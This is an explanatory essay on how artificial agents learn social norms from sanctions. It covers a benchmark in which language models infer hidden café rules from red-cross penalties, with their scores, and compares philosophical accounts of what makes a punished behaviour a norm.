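Unlike walls, rules don't block movement. An agent that breaks the rule completes its move, but it loses 20 points, and a red cross that everyone can see appears on it for one step. Reaching a goal earns 10 points, so one violation cancels the reward for the entire task.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule. At each step it receives an image of the café and a text listing the agents' positions, chooses a move, and writes its best guess at the rule with a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers call this guess the model's belief. Most of the scripted agents follow the rule, but at least one takes the shortest route even when that breaks the rule, so the newcomer usually has violations to observe.

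The researchers then freeze the belief and test the newcomer in three new episodes in the café (the seen layout) and three in a place it has not visited, such as a bank or a library (the unseen layout). They choose starting points and goals so that the shortest route breaks the rule. An episode ends when the newcomer has reached both goals, or after 100 steps. If $\omega_t$ is 1 when the newcomer breaks the rule at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, the main score for an episode is

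$$\text{joint success} = \mathbb{1}[\text{both goals reached}] \times \mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_t \omega_t = 0\Big].$$

A newcomer that stands still breaks no movement rule but scores zero, and so does one that reaches both goals with a single violation.

### How well the models did

| | Joint success, seen layout | Joint success, unseen layout | Task completion, seen layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
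| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Deep Q-network, simple | 8.0% | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| Deep Q-network, image-based | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human performance (25 rules) | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |

The language models found the task itself easy but had trouble learning the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success more than doubled when the researchers told it the rule. What the models learned carried over well to new places. Four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3% on the seen layout.

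The ranking of the top two models is less certain than it looks in the table. A model uses the same belief about a rule in all three tests of that rule, so its score depends more on 50 beliefs than on 150 separate episodes. If every belief led to either three successes or none, the standard error of Claude Opus 5's score would be about 7 points, and its 11-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could be chance. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.7% of the tests on queueing rules, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on allocation rules.

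The human figure shows that people can solve the task, but it doesn't measure how well they usually do, because the researchers report only the best performance on each rule. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 rules, so about four people tried each one.

The deep Q-networks treated a sanction only as a loss. The researchers trained a separate network for each rule, for a million steps. Without the penalties for violations and collisions, the networks completed almost every task on the seen layout but usually broke the rule. With the penalties, they waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of the episodes they waited the whole time. They seem to have learned that moving was dangerous without learning which moves to avoid. A milder form of this clumsy caution may have held back the agents with two taboo berries.

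### Which evidence changed the models' beliefs

To follow learning over time, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how well each belief matched the true rule on a scale from 1 to 7. Human raters agreed with about 70% of the ratings they checked. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking rules and seeing crosses.

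The model's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after it saw others' violations, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Most people playing the same game reported relying on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol falsely believed from step 40 to step 96 that agents must not move within a distance of six of an agent from another group. Other agents made 173 such moves during that time, and none received a cross. The model changed its belief only when one of its own moves received a cross.

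The unpunished moves should have been decisive. Suppose a group punishes each violation with probability $q$. If the rule that the model believed in were real, the chance of seeing $k$ violations in a row go unpunished would be

$$(1 - q)^k.$$

Here $q$ is 1, so a single unpunished move refutes the belief. Even in a group that punished only 6% of violations, as in the earlier example with free riders, the chance of 173 unpunished violations in a row would be about 1 in 45,000 if the moves were independent. In this café a lack of punishment proved approval, but it was a poor sign of approval among the adults in Quebec, who usually did nothing about a violation.

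How the evidence is presented may explain part of the pattern. The prompt includes a written notice when the newcomer has just broken the rule, and the text memory records its earlier violations. Another agent's violation appears only as a cross in the image for that step, so the model has to notice the cross and work out what the agent had just done. Also describing other agents' violations in words would show how much this difference matters. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the 173 moves amounted to about three per step, each with no cross on the agent that made it.

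Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, helped only a little. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17, training separately for each family. The best of four training methods had the model practice both choosing a permitted move and judging whether another agent's move broke the rule. It raised joint success from 0% to 13.7%, or 7 of 51 test episodes.

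The model had learned the exercises themselves much better than this suggests. Its accuracy at judging moves under rules it had not trained on rose from 53.4%, close to guessing, to 83.6%. But during a full episode, its stated beliefs still hardly changed when another agent broke the rule. It could apparently use the record of others' conduct to answer a direct question about a move, but not to revise its account of the rule.

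### A habit that nobody punishes

Members of a group share habits as well as rules, and a newcomer that only copies what others do can't tell the two apart. Sanctions should help, because breaking a habit isn't punished. To test this, the researchers took eight rules on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the background agents an extra habit that never drew a cross. The agents all left by the same door when the rule was about how or when to move, and all waited one step after each move when it was about access or allocation.

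These habits were good distractors because either could have been the rule. The 50 rules include one that requires everyone to leave by the left door and one that forbids moving on two consecutive steps. An observer who saw only that agents waited after every move could not have known whether a rule required it.

GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of the eight rules and did worse on the other two, both of which forbid the use of a door. It never mistook the agents' habit of waiting after every move for the rule. In one of the door cases, however, it inferred a rule about queueing or giving way to explain the pauses, and missed the rule about the door.

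The beliefs are better evidence than the perfect scores. Joint success counts only violations of the real rule, so a newcomer that copied the pauses would lose only time, and on a grid this small it could usually still finish within 100 steps. The test also covers only rules the model had already mastered, none of them about queueing. Some of the decline on the two door rules may be chance, since the model's replies vary from run to run and the researchers don't report a repeat run without the habit.

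Models add false rules even when nobody plants a habit. The researchers split Claude Opus 5's final beliefs into separate rules and found that 43% were neither part of the true rule nor implied by it. For example, the model correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. Such additions lower joint success only if they stop the newcomer from reaching its goals.

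The distractor test shows how sanctions can separate a rule from a habit, because agents receive a cross for every violation of the rule but none for departing from the habit. This helps only if some agent departs from the habit. All the background agents shared it, so only the newcomer could provide that evidence, for instance by moving twice in a row and receiving no cross. A newcomer that copied the group from the start would not have learned that the habit was optional.

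Copying of this kind is common in the experiments in *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), where the newcomer exchanges messages with a group that discusses exam questions. The group shares its reasoning only with those whose messages follow a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol, and replies "No response" to everyone else. The newcomer is a small model, Gemma-3 4B. A second model tries to infer the rule and edits the newcomer's messages to fit it.

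The researchers gave individual members of the group habits that had no effect on access. The better a model followed the true rule, the more of these habits it also copied. One model identified the required lightning-bolt symbol, but it also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as requirements, although these were only habits. Methods that used information about which messages the group had refused copied somewhat fewer habits, which suggests that attention to sanctions helps.

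Copying everything is sensible when it has no drawback. If the rule requires a message to contain something, a message with everything the others use will satisfy it, while leaving something out risks exclusion. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave copying a drawback by limiting replies to 200 words and giving group members habits such as opening with a sonnet. The models did not become more selective. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the models that edited the messages, both correct answers and rule-following fell by more than half. Children, by contrast, copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a drawback.

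The two studies are compatible because their sanctions differ in how much they reveal. A red cross appears immediately after the offending move, whereas a refusal doesn't show what was wrong with the message. GPT-5.6 Sol is also stronger than most of the models Wynn and colleagues used, so its success with the habits may depend on both its ability and unusually clear sanctions.

### Inferring rules from conduct alone

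A learner can also infer a rule without seeing sanctions, by comparing how others behave with how they would behave if the rule existed. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built agents that assume everyone else knows and generally follows the same rules while pursuing their own goals. When others pass up something they would normally want, a rule is one possible explanation.

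For each possible rule $\nu$, the learner starts with a low probability and updates it whenever another agent takes an action $a$ in a situation $s$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\nu)}{1 - P_{\text{new}}(\nu)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(\nu)}{1 - P_{\text{old}}(\nu)} \times \frac{\pi(a \mid s, \nu)}{\pi(a \mid s, \text{no rule})},$$

where $\pi(a \mid s, \nu)$ is the probability that an agent following the rule would take that action. The learner works this out by planning from the other agent's point of view. It assumes that $\pi(a \mid s, \nu)$ is proportional to $e^{Q^{\nu}(s, a)}$, where $Q^{\nu}(s, a)$ is the long-term value of the action to an agent that wants to follow the rule. Breaking the rule lowers that value, so violations are less likely under the rule.

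For example, suppose the rule is not to take apples from another agent's land, and the learner is at first 5% sure that it exists. An agent beside such an apple would take it with probability 0.9 without the rule and 0.1 with it (the numbers are invented). Each time an agent leaves the apple alone, the odds that the rule exists rise ninefold, so three acts of compliance raise the learner's confidence from 5% to 32%, 81% and then 97%. The same kind of evidence hardly changed the language models' beliefs.

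Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a world with apples, a river that needs cleaning and marked territories. Three experienced agents followed five rules, while one learner watched and acted among them, considering 68 candidate rules. It learned most of the five rules within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn norms from rewards and zaps need millions.

But the learner also believed in many rules that did not exist. After 300 steps, it had learned 83% of the real rules on average, or about four of the five, along with roughly nine false ones. Only 32% of the rules it believed in were real, down from 47% a quarter of the way through.

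Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones, and the learner judged each candidate separately. If a duty to clean applies when the river is more than 30% polluted, for example, it also applies at 40%. Other false rules came from patterns in behavior that the inferred rule did not cause. The learner concluded that nobody may move when more than 55% of the river is polluted, because it never saw anyone do so. The river never got that dirty, since the agents kept cleaning it.

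Red crosses would correct some of these errors but not all. The learner was only 40% confident in a real rule that farmers must pay their cleaners in apples, because farmers often failed to catch up with the cleaner they owed. It treated these missed payments as evidence against the rule. A cross after each one would have shown that the rule existed. But neither a cross nor its absence could have corrected the belief about the polluted river, because nobody was in a position to test it.

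The agents follow the rules they believe in because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built in a penalty for breaking them. With that motive, three learners that began without any shared rules came to agree on some, many of them silly. Rules could also outlast the agents that first held them. A ban on overusing the apples survived when agents lived for only 50 steps and novices replaced them. Duties that applied only to certain roles disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because a novice had just one other agent in its role to learn from.

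### Sanctions without a punisher

The program, rather than any agent, punishes violations in *NormGym*. It checks each move against the rule and draws the cross. It never misses a violation or marks an innocent agent, and no agent has to give up anything to enforce the rule. The newcomer also learns from the prompt that a cross means a violation of the social norm. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can interpret sanctions, but not whether sanctions would arise or persist. It also leaves out part of normative competence as the researchers define it, because the newcomer can't sanction others and so never has to learn when to do so.

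Zaps in the berry games are much harder to interpret than these crosses, because agents often leave violations unpunished and also zap rivals that have broken no rule. A model with a perfect score on *NormGym* could still mistake fights over berries for enforcement.

The benchmark would be more like these games if crosses appeared on only some violations and occasionally on permitted moves. A version in which crosses depended on whether a seat or door was contested, regardless of the rule, would test whether a newcomer can recognize that a group has no norm to learn.

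## Whether observed sanctioning is enough to call a behavior a norm

A group whose members fight over seats can punish as regularly as a group with a rule about seating. Whether the first group also has a norm depends on how we define a norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, some authors identify norms with observable, recurrent behavior, while others look only at people's normative beliefs and expectations. The choice of definition matters a lot for learning agents, because researchers can count how often they zap each other but usually can't ask them what they believe.

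### Punishment based on a shared classification

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) explain how a community could have law without police. Its members share a way of classifying acts as wrongful or not, and they punish wrongful acts themselves. For this to count as law, an identifiable body, such as a merchants' guild, must also have deliberately chosen the classification. Without that condition, the account also fits social norms, and Vinitsky and colleagues cite Hadfield and Weingast for the idea that norms are classifiers.

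In the model, two buyers pay a seller in advance, and the seller sometimes has a chance to cheat one of them and save the cost of delivery. The only available punishment is to stop buying for a period. With price $P$, delivery cost $c$ and discount factor $\delta$, a boycott by one buyer takes $\delta(P - c)$ from the seller and a boycott by both takes twice as much. Cheating therefore pays if only the victim boycotts, but not if both buyers do, when

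$$\delta(P - c) < c < 2\delta(P - c).$$

If the price is 10, delivery costs 5.5 and the discount factor is 0.9, the seller saves 5.5 by cheating. It loses 4.05 if one buyer stays away and 8.1 if both do.

The other buyer has to give up a purchase to punish a wrong it did not suffer. Suppose the goods are worth 15 to this buyer, the price is 10, and the seller would otherwise cheat it a fifth of the time. A purchase is then worth $0.8 \times 15 - 10 = 2$ on average, but 5 if the threat of a boycott keeps the seller honest. By joining the boycott, the buyer loses 2 once and gains 3 in every later period. If it doesn't join, the others conclude that the shared classification no longer serves this buyer's interests, and the threat no longer deters the seller. A self-interested bystander therefore has good reason to punish, though its own stake in the seller's honesty means it isn't strictly a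 third party.

Buyers must share a classification of what counts as cheating. If they often disagreed, a buyer that kept trading might have judged the case differently, and nobody could tell whether that buyer still supported the arrangement. Hadfield and Weingast also expect the classification to give the same result whoever applies it.

The definitions in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) and in the 2026 theory of Leibo and colleagues also require the pattern of sanctioning to be conventional, meaning that a different past would have led to different sanctions.

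### Expectations, attitudes and signals

Punishment is optional in the account that Cristina Bicchieri (2006) gives in *The Rules We Live By*. She defines a social norm for situations in which people's interests partly conflict. A rule is a norm in a population if enough members know that it applies and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

- They believe that enough others follow it.
- They believe that enough others expect them to follow it, and may also be prepared to sanction them.

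Some people comply with a norm only if they might be sanctioned, while others comply because it is expected of them. Bicchieri contrasts norms with habits such as brushing her teeth, which she would keep up whatever others did. But she wouldn't ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority.

A norm in this sense changes what people want. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player most wants to defect while the other cooperates. A player who follows a norm of cooperation most wants both to cooperate, but would rather both defect than be the only one who cooperates. This turns the dilemma into a coordination problem, where cooperation depends on what each player expects of the other.

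Bicchieri treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions, which show in what someone would do if circumstances changed, so researchers could apply her account to agents that can't speak. The berry-eating agents of Köster and colleagues still avoided the harmless taboo berry when they were alone in a test room. That looks more like brushing one's teeth, which people do regardless of what others do, than like following a norm. But the test didn't show whether the agents' compliance was conditional, because an agent alone in a room has no evidence that others have stopped avoiding the berry or punishing those who eat it.

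Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood define norms in terms of attitudes in *Explaining Norms* (2013). The lecture notes *Norms-like Patterns* quote them as writing that norms involve "general acceptance of particular normative principles" within a group. The strength of this account is that it distinguishes a group whose members think a rule is right from one with identical punishments whose members are only afraid. Bicchieri draws a related distinction between knowing that violators get punished and recognizing the punishment as legitimate.

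People's own attitudes can differ from their expectations about others, though. In a study from the early 1970s, all the landlords interviewed in Oregon said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Bicchieri also describes women who privately dislike wearing a veil but believe that the others consider it a religious duty. They all comply, and each takes the others' compliance as a sign of conviction. On Bicchieri's account this is a norm, since the women's expectations support it, but it is hard to say that they generally accept it.

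Herbert Gintis (2010), in *Social norms as choreography*, argues that norms are shared signals that direct each person's actions, much as a choreographer directs dancers. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* illustrates this with two drivers at a crossing with a light. In this example, a norm combines a prescription for how a driver should respond to the light with a description of how the other driver will respond.

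Suppose each driver gets 3 if both stop and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that driver gets 4 and the one who stops gets 1. The lights are never green for both, and they are red for both with probability $b$. The rest of the time each driver is equally likely to have the green light. A driver who sees red should stop if

$$3b + 1 \times \frac{1 - b}{2} \;\ge\; 4b + 0 \times \frac{1 - b}{2},$$

which holds as long as $b$ is at most one third. (Both sides leave out the same factor, the overall chance of seeing red.) A driver who sees green knows that the other has a red light, so going is best. Both drivers then do best by obeying the lights, and nobody has to fine anyone. If the lights were red for both more often, a driver who saw red would do better by going, and the norm would fail.

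This account explains order without punishment, but it does little to explain why anyone ought to obey. Lahno (2016), in *Norms as Equilibria*, surveys Gintis and Bicchieri and concludes that traditional rational choice theory can't fully capture normativity or the motivating power of norms. This objection matters more for deciding whether reward-driven agents have anything like human norms than for predicting what they will do.

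### Extortion, bullying and bounties

Regular and targeted punishment isn't sufficient for a norm. Imagine four agents that guard the only path to an orchard and zap any agent that passes without handing over half its apples. They zap those that refuse nine times out of ten and hardly ever zap those that comply. Other agents soon learn to comply, so the behavior is stable and deviations draw punishment, but this is extortion, not a norm. Hadfield and Weingast exclude a similar case by assuming that no buyer can get better terms from an honest seller by threatening to start a boycott.

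Bullying can involve a whole group. Fifteen agents might zap the sixteenth at every opportunity, whatever it does. Or all sixteen might fire at any agent already frozen, because it is an easy target. The taboo berry game also has bounty hunting, in which agents zap anyone with a mark and collect 15 points each time.

A defender of the sanction account can reply that a pattern of sanctioning must be shared and impartial to count as a norm. The guards' zapping isn't shared, because travelers who pay don't zap travelers who refuse. Zapping one particular agent whatever it does isn't impartial. Researchers can test for both by checking whether agents that get zapped for a behavior also zap others for it. Punishers may themselves do what they punish. If free riders zap other free riders, as some players did in the 16-city data, the standard isn't just something one group uses against another.

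This reply doesn't exclude the bounty hunters, who all zap any marked agent. Requiring that punishers not gain would exclude them, but it would also exclude Hadfield and Weingast's buyers, who boycott to get better deliveries. The requirement would also be awkward for medieval Iceland, which plainly had laws although its enforcers could profit. Enforcers can have selfish motives, so it seems better to ask whose standard they enforce. If the researchers attached the mark to a different berry, the trained agents would immediately start punishing those who ate it, because they respond only to the mark. They therefore enforce the researchers' rule rather than their own. Since an identifiable body chose that rule deliberately, the berry game is closer to Hadfield and Weingast's idea of law than to a social norm.

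Punishment can also be shared and impartial but serve only part of a group. Hadfield and Weingast consider adding a third buyer, a peasant, to two buyers from the elite. If the elite buyers can deter the seller by themselves, their classification may include only wrongs against the elite, and both can apply it consistently. Bicchieri likewise allows that one group may impose norms on another, whose members mostly conform out of fear. In a berry field, agents that prefer red berries might be numerous enough to stop everyone else from planting green ones. This still seems to be a norm, since norms can be unjust, but it would be misleading to say the whole group approves of it.

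Another difficulty is specific to trained agents, which may all punish the same act without relying on precedent. Sixteen agents with the same learning algorithm may each have discovered separately that punishing it increases reward, whereas many people who grew up apart and punish the same act have probably learned to do so from a common culture.

Comparing independent groups helps show whether a punished behavior is a convention. If twenty groups were each equally likely to settle on either of two standards, the chance that all twenty would choose the same one would be $2 \times (1/2)^{20}$, or about one in 500,000, so if they all do, the game itself probably favors that standard. If the groups punish different things, their histories must have caused the difference. In the Classifier Norm Model experiments, some groups settled on blue fields and others on different colors, so history probably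 shaped their choice. Zapping of gray agents would be weaker evidence of a convention, because the game gives every group the same reasons to do it. A standard that every group shares can still be a norm, however. As the psychologist Cecilia Heyes notes in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, most human societies forbid killing and assault, perhaps because they found similar solutions to similar problems.

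### Norms that leave nothing to punish

A norm can also exist without observed punishment. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, once the threat of a joint boycott is credible, the seller stops cheating in the ways that the classification forbids. An observer who arrived at that point would never see a boycott, although both buyers would start one if the seller cheated. Bicchieri makes a similar point about prohibitions. People seldom stare at strangers they pass in the street, but their behavior alone doesn't show whether they are following a rule or simply don't want to stare.

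The sanction theorist can answer that the disposition to punish is what matters, and researchers can test for it by planting agents that deviate. This test fits Hadfield and Weingast's account well, because the response to a deviation is part of their equilibrium. A negative result can also carry some weight. If residents ignore 300 independent deviations, researchers can be 95% confident that they punish fewer than 1% of such acts, because a group that punished 1% would let all 300 pass only about 5% of the time.

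Planting a deviator may not be enough when people avoid the situations that a norm covers. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers who were expected to share food and return favors. They hunted alone and in secret to avoid meeting anyone with a claim to the meat, and they repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbor could offer help and expect something in return. The norms explain this behavior even though nobody followed or broke them. A researcher would have to stage the situation, for example by bringing a hunter with a fresh catch face to face with a neighbor.

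Other norms may draw no punishment even when someone breaks them in public. A driver who runs a red light in the crossing example risks a collision, but no one imposes a fine. Heyes also reviews experiments in natural settings, where people rarely paid to punish on behalf of others when nobody was watching. People in small-scale societies seldom do so unless they or their relatives have suffered serious harm. She suspects laboratory games exaggerate the desire to punish, because participants know an experimenter is watching and may want to make a good impression. Groups with many norms might therefore show little costly third-party punishment, and a beam that fines its target may be too crude to represent a frown or a remark.

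If agents don't respond to deviators that a researcher places among them, there is no norm under the sanction account, but Bicchieri's account requires another test. The researcher could place a trained planter in three groups, one where all the other agents plant, one where half do, and one where they only eat, and see whether it keeps planting. This test is difficult because planting also brings less reward when few others do it. The researcher would have to keep berries ripening at the same rate in all three groups, so that only the other agents' behavior differed.

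Even then, the test would cover only what the agent expects others to do. A full test of Bicchieri's account would also have to vary what the agent thinks others expect of it, and agents that can't speak have few ways to show their expectations other than zapping. For these agents, her account is close to the sanction account in practice, because zaps are almost the only evidence available for either.

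### A finding or a definition

If a norm is by definition a conventional pattern of sanctioning, then a researcher who finds such a pattern has found a norm. But under that definition, saying that agents zap blue planters because they have a norm against planting blue only repeats that they zap blue planters. A loose version of the definition, like that of Yaman and colleagues, is also very easy to meet.

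The definition in *A theory of appropriateness* is stricter, and researchers can find that a given pattern doesn't meet it. The pattern might not depend on precedent, or agents might zap members of their own group but not strangers. Sanctions also might not change anyone's behavior, since agents could zap blue planters twice as often as red ones without reducing blue planting. An experiment could therefore refute the causal claim that agents plant red because blue planters lose points, for example by switching off the beam.

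A thin definition like this has advantages. It applies to agents without language, counts harmful and useless norms as norms, and leaves open how norms work inside an agent. Heyes objects to defining norms as rules in the mind, because such a definition can assume language-like thoughts before anyone has shown that they exist. Defining norms by attitudes raises a similar problem for neural networks, since there is no agreed way to find an attitude in one.

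However, the word "norm" suggests more than the definition guarantees. People who accept a rule against free riding can usually recognize a new way of doing it. Hadfield and Weingast expect a lasting legal order to have a method for dealing with circumstances nobody foresaw. Agents that zap anyone who looks gray may be unable to recognize new kinds of free riding. An agent could plant one berry from time to time to keep a planter's color and spend the rest of its time eating. If the others never learned to zap it, they would be enforcing a rule about color, not free riding.

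Hadfield and Weingast also require the classification to express a judgment, for instance that some agents would prefer the act not to happen. Calling a pricing policy illegal monopolization is normative, while predicting that it will drive out competitors is only descriptive. By this standard, the classifier in the Classifier Norm Model is descriptive, because it estimates when agents will fire. It guides behavior only because the designers built in a reward for following it. Even if that reward turns the prediction into a judgment, the judgment comes partly from the designers.

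### Whether simple learning can produce norms

Heyes and her critics disagree about a similar problem in people and other animals. She divides normative behavior into compliance (doing what the group approves of), enforcement (reacting well to approved behavior and badly to disapproved behavior), and commentary (saying what people ought to do). In her view, early compliance and enforcement need only ordinary learning processes that many species share.

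Three-year-olds, for example, often protest when a puppet handles an object differently from an adult they have just watched. They may understand the adult's action as a rule, but Heyes thinks they may simply prefer the familiar outcome, or have learned that saying "Stop!" ends something unpleasant and earns an adult's approval. She also cites studies in which people rated faces or music, and hearing that others agreed with them activated the brain's reward system, much as food or money does.

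Zapping agents fit this description closely. They comply and enforce through reinforcement learning, and they produce no commentary. If Heyes is right that simple learning is enough for enforcement, learning to zap from rewards doesn't by itself rule out an agent's zaps as enforcement.

Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, reply that this creates a dilemma. If compliance and enforcement are enough, many cognitively simple species would be normative agents, which Monsó and Moore find improbable. They ask whether even fruit flies would qualify. Female flies that watch others mate come to prefer males of the same color, and these preferences spread through a population as local traditions. If commentary is also necessary, animals without language can't have norms by definition, which assumes the answer to the question.

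Heyes has a good answer to the fruit fly case. She counts behavior as compliance, rather than mere conformity, to the extent that it matches what the group enforces or says. The flies copy one another's choices, but nothing in the example suggests that they punish a fly that chooses differently. The dilemma remains, though. She also notes that wasps, mole rats and fairy wrens attack members of their own species that fail to cooperate, so these animals seem to have both the behavior and some enforcement of it.

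Bystanders' reactions are harder to interpret in chimpanzees. Monsó and Moore cite a report that chimpanzees scream when they see aggression against infants, even unrelated ones. But when researchers showed chimpanzees videos of strangers killing an infant, they looked longer at these than at other scenes of aggression, but only one reacted with a display. They may have noticed that something unusual was happening without caring much about it.

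Monsó and Moore also distinguish "I do not like your behavior" from "Your behavior is inappropriate". A speaker who says the second is appealing to a standard beyond their own preference. Agents can't express this difference with a zap, but which agent fires may be a clue, since an agent that lost nothing is less likely to be making a personal complaint. Even third-party punishment can't show that any agent has the concept of a standard, though.

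One way around the dilemma is to treat normativity as a matter of degree. In *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022) describes how agents represent norms on three separate scales: how many individuals a norm covers, how independent the motive to follow it is of outside rewards, and how strongly violations lead to correction. He thinks great apes probably don't represent social norms as people do, and he notes that evidence of third-party punishment among them is elusive.

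On these scales, different learning agents have different parts of what people have. In the taboo berry game, the rule covers every agent and agents correct violations heavily, but their motive for doing so depends on a bounty. Agents with the Classifier Norm Model have a built-in motive to punish but none to comply. The language models in *NormGym* can state a rule and sometimes follow it, but they can't sanction anyone. A zapping agent may correct others more readily than a chimpanzee does simply because its designers reward it for zapping, so enforcement alone is a poor measure of how much an agent understands about norms.

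### The experiments compared

The first table lists what the main experiments can show about punishment. A dash means that the question doesn't apply, because a matrix, formula or program decides whom to punish.

| Experiment | Who sets the rule | Who gains from punishing | Was targeting measured against opportunity? | Were deviations planted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Nobody | The zapper, which gets more apples | No | No |
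| Allelopathic Harvest, original version | Nobody | The zapper, when it wins a berry | No | No |
| Taboo berries | The researchers | The zapper, if the target has a mark | No | Only marked agents, in single-agent tests |
| Classifier Norm Model | The group, starting from its early zaps | The zapper, through the pseudoreward and sometimes a berry | Unclear | No |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus for punishing | The researchers | The punisher, with the larger bonus | No | No |
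| Division of labor | A search for the best matrix | The punisher | – | – |
| Adaptive punishment | Each agent, from its own losses | Nobody directly | – | – |
| *NormGym* | The researchers | Nobody | – | Yes, by scripted agents |

The second table applies the four accounts to the same experiments. "Not shown" means that the experiment provides no evidence of a norm in that sense, not that it rules one out. None of the experiments tested whether agents accept a principle, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the agents have norms in the attitude account's sense.

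| Experiment | Shared classification with punishment | Expectations | Attitudes | Coordinating signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Allelopathic Harvest, original version | A convention, with enforcement unknown | A convention | Not shown | Possible, with the field's color as the signal |
| Taboo berries | Enforcement of the researchers' rule, closer to law | Doubtful, since agents also comply when alone | Not shown | Possible, with the berry's color as the signal |
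| Classifier Norm Model | A norm, with a built-in motive to enforce it | Not shown | Not shown | Possible, with the field's color as the signal |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus for punishing | Enforcement of the researchers' rule | Not shown | Not shown | Possible, with reputation as the signal |
| Division of labor | A norm only if automatic sanctions count | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
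| Adaptive punishment | No norm, since each agent has its own standard | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| *NormGym* | A rule that no agent enforces | Models state the rule, but nobody tested whether compliance is conditional | Models state the rule, but not whether they accept it | Possible for rules about queues and seats |
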